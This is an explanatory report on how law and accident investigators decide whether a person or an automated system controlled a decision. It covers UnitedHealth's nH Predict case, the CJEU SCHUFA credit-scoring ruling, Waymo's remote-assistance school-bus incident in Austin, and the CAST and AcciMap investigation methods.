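The order also covers records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. If the 1% target existed and employees were penalized for missing it, these records should show it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines. Those would help test how accurate the predictions were, but would reveal little about whether an employee could ignore a prediction without being penalized.

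Elkins did not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions, because that is a question for a later stage. In May 2026 the court gave the company more time to produce the documents and reset the deadlines for evidence and for seeking class status. UnitedHealth then tried to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would alter a price set under a regulator's authority. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

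According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins allowed the change at a hearing on 1 September 2026 and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. The court has not yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

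## SCHUFA 2023: when the law treats a score as the decision

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only informs a decision that a doctor makes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan and supplies it to lenders. It similarly argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, that the lenders make the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating a score can itself be a decision in law if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

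### A refused loan

*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her what her score was and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted. It added that it only sent information to its customers, which made the actual decisions.

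SCHUFA scores a person by assigning them to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicting that they will behave as the group has. The score therefore depends partly on how other people repaid their debts, and OQ could not check it without knowing which characteristics SCHUFA had used.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.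 Another article entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information.

### How the score became the decision

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly, because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts that change their legal position. It held that the result of a creditworthiness calculation could be a decision.

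Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was "profiling", the GDPR's term for automated evaluation of a person, so it met the automation condition. For the effects condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to refusal "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, even if the bank issues the refusal.

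Because the court treated the calculation of the score as the decision, the automation condition concerned what happened at SCHUFA, where software produced the score. A loan officer at the bank who reads every application does not change that. The officer's work matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank draws on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* gives a similar interpretation, that human involvement at the banks made no difference because their staff followed the scores in almost all credit decisions.

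The court also looked at what would happen if it accepted SCHUFA's argument. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have made no decision. The bank might have to explain its decision, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The applicant could ask both and learn nothing useful from either. The court called this a gap in legal protection and thought companies could use it to get round Article 22.

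Article 22 prohibits automated decisions of this kind in principle, even if nobody complains, so a score that lenders draw on strongly is unlawful unless an exception applies. The only German provision that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring regulated the use of scores, not their calculation. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left that court to decide the question.

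The judgment does not define "draws strongly" or give a percentage. At one point it describes the score as playing a "determining role" in granting credit, which sounds stricter, but the formal ruling uses only "draws strongly". A bank that treats a score as the most important of several factors might draw strongly on it without the score playing a determining role.

### Objections to the test

The Wiesbaden court made the finding about refusals "in almost all cases". The CJEU did not examine lending records, because in this kind of procedure it interprets the law and takes the facts from the national court. SCHUFA said after the ruling that most of its customers did not treat its score as the sole deciding factor. If that is right, the ruling may apply to fewer lenders than the judgment implies. But the test is conditional, so it could still be sound even if the finding about German banks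 was wrong.

A more serious difficulty is that the finding describes how often low scores and refusals go together without establishing that the scores caused the refusals. A bank that already knows an applicant has missed several payments might refuse the loan without any score. The Australian court in the Buzzle case required a causal link before it would treat an outsider as a shadow director, but the CJEU did not discuss an equivalent requirement. The link is easy to infer when a bank has little information of its own, but not when it examines each applicant's finances.

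Scorers can also point to contracts that forbid lenders from relying on the score alone. Such a contract is evidence of who had formal authority, but the CJEU's test concerns what lenders do in practice, so the clause helps only if lenders follow it. Even then, a lender can comply and still meet the test, which asks whether it draws strongly on the score. A bank might do so while also considering an applicant's income.

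The objection that a scorer may not know how lenders use its score is harder to answer. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does, so the scorer's duties depend on its customers' conduct. A scorer can ask its customers about their procedures or make access conditional on regular reports. Lenders also send credit agencies data about the loans they have made, which gives the agencies some idea of how often low-scoring applicants get loans, but doesn't show them why a lender refused someone. In practice, a cautious scorer would have to assume that at least some customers draw strongly on its scores, and comply with Article 22 for all of them.

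EU lawmakers could instead have required lenders to get an explanation from the scorer and pass it on. That would have left the duty to explain with the company that refused the loan, but it would have needed new legislation, and the court had to work with the existing text.

### The right to an explanation

According to the South African law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorised the scoring. The German government's first attempt to write a clearer exemption lapsed with the early election of 2025.

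SCHUFA also left open how detailed an explanation has to be, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out. The CJEU took up that question in an Austrian case, which its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision.

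Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied, but need not disclose the algorithm. A complex formula would be of little use to most people. The court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. A scorer could say, for example, that the applicant would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the two sides' interests, whereas SCHUFA had decided for itself to put secrecy first.

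Such an explanation gives applicants only half of what they need to know about who controlled the decision. The scorer can tell them that one fewer missed payment would have raised their score, but they also need to know whether a higher score would have led to a loan, which only the lender can tell them.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would state when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

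The Commission also wanted to widen the exception for contracts. A company can use that exception only if the automated decision is "necessary". A strict reading would make this requirement almost impossible to meet, because a person could nearly always have made the decision instead. Under the proposal, a company could use the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, accepted the second change more readily than the first. In April 2026 its presidency proposed to keep the prohibition, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), says in its preamble that a company may automate a decision that a human could also make, and that it should choose the least intrusive automated method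 if several would work equally well.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 remains in force. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the June draft redefines "decision", so the SCHUFA test would probably survive. More companies that met the test could then rely on the contract exception, but they would still have to let people contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

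*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), from the German news site Netzpolitik, describes how two researchers, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, applied the Commission's proposal to an earlier Dutch case. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers challenged the decision. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The researchers argue that under the proposal Uber could have defended the automation as necessary for its contracts, even if people could have done the same work.

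They also warn that companies could more easily refuse requests for personal data, for instance by arguing that a worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. This could matter as much as the change to Article 22, because people outside a company often have no other way to find out how much its staff relied on a score.

### One lender, two ways of working

A hypothetical lender makes it easier to compare the SCHUFA test with its counterparts elsewhere. The lender buys scores from an outside agency. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 score below the agency's recommended limit and 800 score above it. The lender's loan officers follow the recommendation in 960 cases (96%) and depart from it in 40.

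The 96% figure alone does not reveal how often a low score leads to refusal. If all 40 departures are loans to people with low scores, the lender refuses 160 of the 200:

(200 − 40) / 200 = 80%

If all 40 are refusals of people with good scores, it refuses all 200, or 100%. The second pattern clearly fits "in almost all cases", while the first probably does not.

Suppose the lender refuses all 200. It could still work in either of two ways:

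- **Careful:** An officer spends half an hour on each application, reads the applicant's bank statements, understands what the score measures and can approve a low-scoring applicant without anyone's permission.
- **Hurried:** An officer has one minute, sees only the score and the applicant's income, and needs a manager's approval to lend to anyone with a low score.

The table shows how six laws would apply when a lender refuses a low-scoring applicant. It leaves out exemptions for particular kinds of lender and treats New York City's law as if it covered loans.

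| Law | Operative words | Status | Careful lender | Hurried lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | "draws strongly" | In force | Uncertain | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "materially influencing" | Main duties due in December 2027 | Covered | Covered |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "meaningful human involvement" | In force since February 2026 | Not covered | Probably covered |
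| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Enforced since July 2023, for hiring and promotion only | Depends on the score's weight | Covered |
| California privacy regulations | "substantially replace" | Businesses must comply from January 2027 | Not covered | Covered |
| Colorado's 2026 law | "materially influence" | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Probably covered | Covered |

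The careful lender's position under SCHUFA is uncertain. The CJEU inferred strong reliance from the pattern of refusals, and both lenders have the same pattern, but the careful lender's officers may have reached the same conclusions independently.

The EU AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, which the preamble defines as having no effect on the decision's substance. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, as credit scoring does. So if the scoring program counts as AI, the Act covers it however carefully the officers work. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on the classification, and lawmakers have since postponed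 the high-risk duties by 16 months.

In Britain, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The hurried officer's minute at the screen would be hard to defend as meaningful involvement, because the officer can agree with a low score but cannot reject it. The law usually allows even a solely automated decision if the lender tells the applicant about it and lets them contest it and obtain human intervention. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

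New York City's rules cover an employer that relies on a score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that never assigns explicit weights can argue that its score is just one of many considerations, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove.

California's regulations define human involvement in more detail than the British law does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The hurried officer fails at least the last requirement. An earlier draft would also have covered a score that a person used as a "key factor" in deciding, which is close to the SCHUFA test, but the regulator dropped that wording in 2025. Many lenders will also fall partly outside the regulations, because California's privacy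 law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

In 2024 Colorado passed a law covering systems that assisted in a decision and could alter the outcome, which would have included almost any credit score. The state postponed that law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law requires the output to have affected the outcome as more than a trivial factor. A score would probably still meet that condition if a careful officer gave it any real weight.

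The British and Californian tests come closest to measuring de facto control, because they depend on whether the officer could realistically have refused to follow the score. They are also the easiest to satisfy on paper. The hurried lender could give its officers written authority to approve low-scoring applicants and then criticise anyone who used it. To notice this, a regulator would need records of reviewing time, overrides and discipline, much like those the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce. The SCHUFA test is harder to evade by rewriting a procedure, because it depends on what happens to people with low scores, but it may also catch a careful lender whose officers agree with a reliable score.

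## Waymo in Austin 2026: remote staff who advise a driverless car

In Waymo's driverless taxis, the machine formally drives and people advise it, whereas in the earlier cases a person or an organisation formally made the decision, often on a machine's advice. On 12 January 2026, one of these taxis stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a question about the bus to a remote assistance centre. An agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer, and the taxi drove past while the bus was picking up children.

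### Remote driving and remote assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, which means the automated system does all the driving within set areas or conditions and nobody has to be ready to take over.

J3016 distinguishes two ways a person elsewhere can help a driverless car. In remote driving, the person performs some or all of the driving task in real time, for example by steering or braking. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice while the car's system keeps driving.

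A person who steers a car from an office is clearly driving it, but the distinction between driving and advising is less clear when the person only answers a question. J3016 counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, so someone who tells a car that a traffic light is green has arguably done some of the driving as well as supplied information.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that these remote staff are drivers. Waymo has called a remote answer just one additional input to its software. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He suggests that a Waymo may effectively drop to Level 2 while it waits for help, which means a person has to supervise the automation continuously.

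The pedal comparison is a good reply to the claim that an input cannot amount to control. The Level 2 suggestion is weaker because Waymo's agents do not supervise the drive and have no brake. Calling them drivers would make them responsible for something they cannot do.

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless truck company, to dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow an entire flight, while its own agents respond only to requests from a car.

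### How a Waymo asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to a human agent. According to ABC15, an Arizona television station, the request can be a multiple-choice question, and agents can check the car's cameras and sensors before they answer. They can also give the car a path to follow.

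Waymo described the process in more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026. The software may send a request even when it could confidently proceed. An available agent with the right certification takes the request, usually answers within seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for another. The software keeps driving in the meantime, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

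About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. Such a small team can cope only if requests are rare or very short.

The software can "decide to use or reject" the advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In one of the company's examples, an agent suggests a path and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to cross.

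A company can call a remote agent's answer advice and still program the car to wait for it. Waymo's cars treat traffic lights that have lost power as four-way stops, but a car may first ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and sometimes it waits for the answer before moving. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes how hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

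### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in March 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) relies partly on video of the event.

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, the bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. It stopped in the right lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and wait. The Waymo was coming the other way with nobody inside.

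1. The Waymo stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo's software asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

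Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash. The NTSB has not said how long the agent took or what was on the agent's screen.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the question arose because other vehicles passed the bus. The NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the drivers who illegally passed the bus helped make the software uncertain about whether the car had to wait.

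### Where control lay

Waymo says the agent only advised and the driving software made the final decision. Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, so the company is responsible for a violation whether the mistake came from the software or the staff.

The car had stopped, and it moved off after the agent answered "No", so the agent appears to have supplied the deciding fact. This sequence does not prove that the answer made the car move, because Waymo's software resolves most requests without waiting for a person, and the car might have driven on anyway.

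Even if the answer was decisive, the agent's influence was narrow. The software determined the timing and content of the question, which covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could therefore have meant that either condition was false. The question did not cover whether the car should drive on. The agent may not have known that "No" would allow the car to pass, and could not brake the car once it began passing.

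Waymo designed both the software's role and the agent's. It measures agents on correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies those who make a mistake until they have retrained. These rules encourage agents to be both quick and careful. How agents balance the two depends on how strictly managers enforce each rule, which Waymo has not disclosed.

Waymo's assurance that its software can reject bad advice is more convincing when remote staff suggest a path than when they answer a question about the scene. The software can check a suggested path against sensor data and reject it if the car would hit a cyclist. When the car requests help identifying something, the sensor data may not be enough to show what it is, so the software has less basis for rejecting the answer.

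It can still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose the software is 90% sure that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. In the other 100, they correctly answer "No" 98 times. The share of "No" answers that are wrong is:

18 / (18 + 98) = 15.5%

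Even with very accurate remote agents, a car that drove on whenever an agent answered "No" would pass an active school bus in about one of every six of those cases. If a second agent had to agree, the share would fall to about 0.4%, unless the same poor picture misled both agents, as interference may have misled both Patriot batteries.

Of the two possible mistakes, waiting unnecessarily only delays the car and the traffic behind it, whereas passing an active school bus could kill a child. Waymo could therefore let a single answer keep a car stopped but require stronger evidence before letting it go. The company has to make that choice because neither the agent nor the car can.

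### The headlines and the recall

Two days after the NTSB released its preliminary findings, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). This was wrong, because the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. The magazine blamed human error, although earlier incidents in Austin had already led Waymo to identify a fault in its software.

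By late November 2025, the Austin school district had recorded 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. In one, according to The Robot Report, a car passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road.

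The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. Its engineers identified the problem in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The explanation does not mention remote agents, and the fault it describes could occur without a human response.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says the school district reported five more passings in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix, but that cannot explain the passing on 12 January or another violation on 1 December, reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

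The November fix was meant to make the car wait for a bus with active signals even when waiting obstructed traffic. It could work only if the software treated the signals as active. The agent's "No" may have stopped the software from doing so, in which case it could have followed the new rule correctly and still passed the bus. The January event would then be a different failure from the one behind the recall, but still partly a design failure, because Waymo decided how much a single answer from an agent could change the car's behavior.

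Waymo also decided whether its cars would keep driving near schools while it worked on the problem. The Austin school district asked it to stop operating while students travelled to and from school. On 24 November an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request. By suspending service, it would have lost some rides but protected students from both software faults and wrong answers from remote staff.

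Waymo said its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. The Austin district has recorded thousands of violations, mostly by human drivers, but people drive far more cars there. A fair comparison would depend on how many stopped buses each group encountered.

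### The Senate inquiry

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer acknowledged that some of its agents worked abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Markey's office, sets out what the companies disclosed. The delays below are one-way transmission times and exclude the time an agent needs to think.

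| Company | Location of remote staff | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No, with one limited exception |
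| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | No |

Waymo's exception is a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. An agent can use it to prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help a vehicle. Motional came closest, reporting that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. Those figures do not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

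The companies also claimed that their systems would not act on dangerous advice. Markey's office thought the Austin event cast doubt on this. The event did at least show a Waymo carrying out an illegal manoeuvre after a wrong answer from a remote agent. In its letter, Waymo declined to describe any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part, calling the information commercially confidential. It wrote the letter five weeks after the Austin event and two weeks before the NTSB made the agent's answer public.

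Other concerns in the Senate report are less relevant to the Austin case. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence, but the agent who answered "No" was in Michigan. Markey's office also asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Because the bus remained stopped, an ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly have mattered, but a frozen or poor picture could have.

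Using remote help does not by itself show that a driverless car is unsafe. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, objects to treating Waymo's testimony as a shameful admission. Koopman is far more critical of the company, but also thinks the important question is whether the car and its remote staff are safe enough together. That is harder to judge because the companies refuse to publish how often requests are made, so outsiders cannot tell how often safety depends on an agent's answer.

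### Federal investigations and rules

NHTSA opened an evaluation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025. In November 2026 it replaced the evaluation with a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the regulator found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025.

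Those incidents show that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while NHTSA could collect later incidents over a much longer period. The number of incidents per week could therefore have fallen even if most incidents came after the fix. NHTSA has not published the total.

Waymo said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete measure of violations because they include only those that are detected. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, but buses in many other places do not.

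The NTSB's investigation is also still open. It now includes a Waymo vehicle passing illegally on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can only recommend changes, whereas NHTSA can order a recall.

No federal standard governed remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings in March 2026. An industry group issued a voluntary best practice in 2023, and a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo followed it. Some narrower rules are binding. Zoox trains its remote staff under California regulations, and its federal exemption to operate its vehicles includes training and reporting requirements for remote guidance.

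Markey urged NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations and promised a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, transmission delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Rules on the first three would probably not have prevented the January passing. A reporting rule could be more useful if it required companies to disclose wrong answers from remote staff and what their cars did next. None of the four would directly limit what a car may do based on one answer.

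### The records that would settle the question

Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a car. To establish who controlled the car on 12 January, investigators would need:

- the software's own estimate of whether the bus's signals were active, before the question and after the answer
- the pictures the agent saw, and how long the agent spent on them
- the answers on offer, including any way to say "not sure" or ask a colleague
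- the programmed rule for what the car could do after each answer
- the agent's instructions about school buses and targets for handling time
- the remote assistance records for every other passing in Austin, including those where the car asked nobody

Waymo could also rerun the recorded scene through the software the car was using, changing only the agent's answer. If the car in the rerun stayed stopped after "Yes" and also when no answer came, the agent's "No" made the real car drive on. If it drove on without an answer, the software would have passed the bus anyway. If it drove on even after "Yes", the agent could not have kept the car stopped.

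## How investigators establish who was in control

Waymo could rerun the Austin scene through its software with the remote agent's answer changed. Investigators cannot rerun a decision by a pilot, a ship's master or a loan officer in this way, so they have to use recordings, logs and paperwork, much of it created for other purposes, to work out what each person knew and could have done.

### What each kind of record can prove

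| Evidence | What investigators can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and data recordings | What people said, and how the aircraft, ship or machine moved | What people thought, and where they were looking |
| System logs | What the system calculated, when it displayed the result and for how long | Whether anyone read or understood the display |
| Override records | How often people departed from a recommendation, and sometimes why | Whether those who accepted it agreed with it |
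| Procedures and contracts | Who had formal authority | What people did in practice |
| Training and discipline records | Whether staff knew when to doubt the system, and what happened to those who refused its advice | Whether this influenced a particular decision |
| Interviews | What people believed, and why their actions made sense to them | Whether they remember correctly |

The coast guard captain at Haneda remembered a clearance that is not on any recording. His interview cannot establish what the controller said, but it may show what he believed when he entered the runway, unless the memory formed afterwards.

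Procedures are easy to misuse as evidence. Rasmussen (1997) argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that people in practice never follow rules to the letter, because whoever writes a rule for one task cannot foresee what else its users will be doing at the same time. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule exactly. Investigators who compare someone's conduct with the rule book will therefore nearly always find a violation, but that violation means little until they know how people did the same job when nothing went wrong.

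### Why a click is not a decision

Investigators need more than a log entry to establish that a reviewer decided to accept a recommendation. Someone else may have used the reviewer's account, and some software accepts a recommendation when time runs out and logs it under the name of whoever is on duty. Investigators also need to know what was on the screen, whether the reviewer opened the supporting documents, and what would have happened if the reviewer had clicked "reject".

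Timing can help rule out a proper review. Someone who accepted 60 twelve-page files at three-second intervals did not read them on that screen in that time, although they might have read them earlier on paper. A long interval proves much less, because a reviewer who kept a file open for ten minutes may have studied it or left the desk.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes a chemical plant operator who sent a command from the control room to close a valve. His panel then showed the valve as closed, but the valve had no position sensor, so the panel was displaying only his command. The valve was actually open, and the tank it fed overflowed, injuring several workers. A click log has the same gap, because it records that someone clicked "accept" but not whether they reviewed the recommendation.

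### How CAST works

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, designed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP, her model of accidents). It treats an accident as a failure to keep a process within safe limits, and looks for the reasons in the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines that were supposed to do so. It has nine steps, which analysts can take in a different order or repeat:

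1. Identify the system and the hazard.
2. Set out the limits that had to hold to keep the hazard under control.
3. Draw the control structure, including who instructs whom and what information comes back.
4. List the events that led to the loss.
5. Work out why the physical equipment and safeguards did not prevent it.
6. Move up the structure and ask why each level allowed the failure below it.
7. Check how the controllers communicated and coordinated.
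8. Look for changes that had weakened the structure over time.
9. Recommend improvements.

A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. For each controller, analysts ask what it was responsible for, what it could do, and what picture of the situation it was working from. Leveson calls this picture a process model, which consists of a person's beliefs or a program's data and assumptions.

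### A ship hurries to its berth

A hypothetical port uses a scheduling tool to assign berths. At 01:00 a container ship is 60 nautical miles away and travelling at 12 knots, on schedule to arrive at 06:00. Another ship cancels, and the tool changes the arrival time to 05:00. The master speeds up to 15 knots. At 03:40, in fog, his ship hits a fishing boat and injures two people.

The hazard is a ship moving too fast for the visibility. If the master can see half a mile, he has two minutes to react at 15 knots and two and a half at 12. To control this hazard, the port must not assign a time that a ship can meet only at an unsafe speed, and it must let a master who needs to slow down get a later time. The port's manual appears to provide for both, but the links between the port and the master were different that night.

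| Link | In the port's manual | On the night |
|---|---|---|
| Tool to duty planner | The tool proposes a time, and the planner approves it. | The change takes effect after five minutes unless the planner objects. He is dealing with a broken crane and does not see it. |
| Planner to master | The planner radios the new time, and the master confirms that he can meet it safely. | The tool sends the time in an automatic message. |
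| Master to planner | The master can ask for a later time through the ship's agent. | The agent's office does not open until 07:00. |
| Traffic centre to planner | The centre reports fog, and the planner relaxes the schedule. | The centre warns ships but not the planner, and the tool has no data on visibility. |
| Ship's position to tool | The tool alerts the planner if a ship is struggling to keep its time. | The ship has sped up, so the tool displays it as on time. |

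Investigators can compare a diagram of control as the manual describes it with one of how it worked on the night. The first has the planner between the tool and the ship. In the second, the tool sends a time directly to the ship and gets back only the ship's position, which makes the new time look achievable. Leveson compares two diagrams of this kind for the Überlingen collision, where the link between the two aircraft's TCAS units was the only one still working fully.

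The master was responsible for a safe speed and could have slowed down. He believed the planner had checked the new time against the weather, and that missing it would mean waiting 12 hours for another berth. The planner was responsible for approving changes, and the log lists this change as "approved" under his name, but he did not know about it. The tool's database gave the ship's top speed as 18 knots, so 15 knots counted as achievable.

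Six months earlier, the port's managers had turned on automatic approval. Planners were accepting 98% of changes, so the managers concluded that the planners' review added nothing. They could have kept the review for changes that required a ship to speed up, or for nights with fog.

The master had formal authority over the ship's speed, but the tool's arrival time largely determined it, and the managers had removed the person who was supposed to check that time. Advising masters to take more care in fog would leave the next ship under the same pressure. The port should give masters a direct way to get a later time at night and require a planner's approval for any change that makes a ship go faster.

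### AcciMap and decisions made far apart

CAST works upwards from each controller's responsibilities. An AcciMap shows how decisions by people who may never have met combined to produce an accident. The method grew out of the work of Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, who developed it with a colleague in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000).

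To make an AcciMap, an analyst writes the physical events along the bottom of a page and adds a row for each level above them, from staff and managers up to the company, its regulators and the government. The analyst places each decision that influenced the accident in the row of whoever made it and draws an arrow to whatever it affected. The analyst then looks for decisions that influenced many others, and for warnings that never reached the higher levels.

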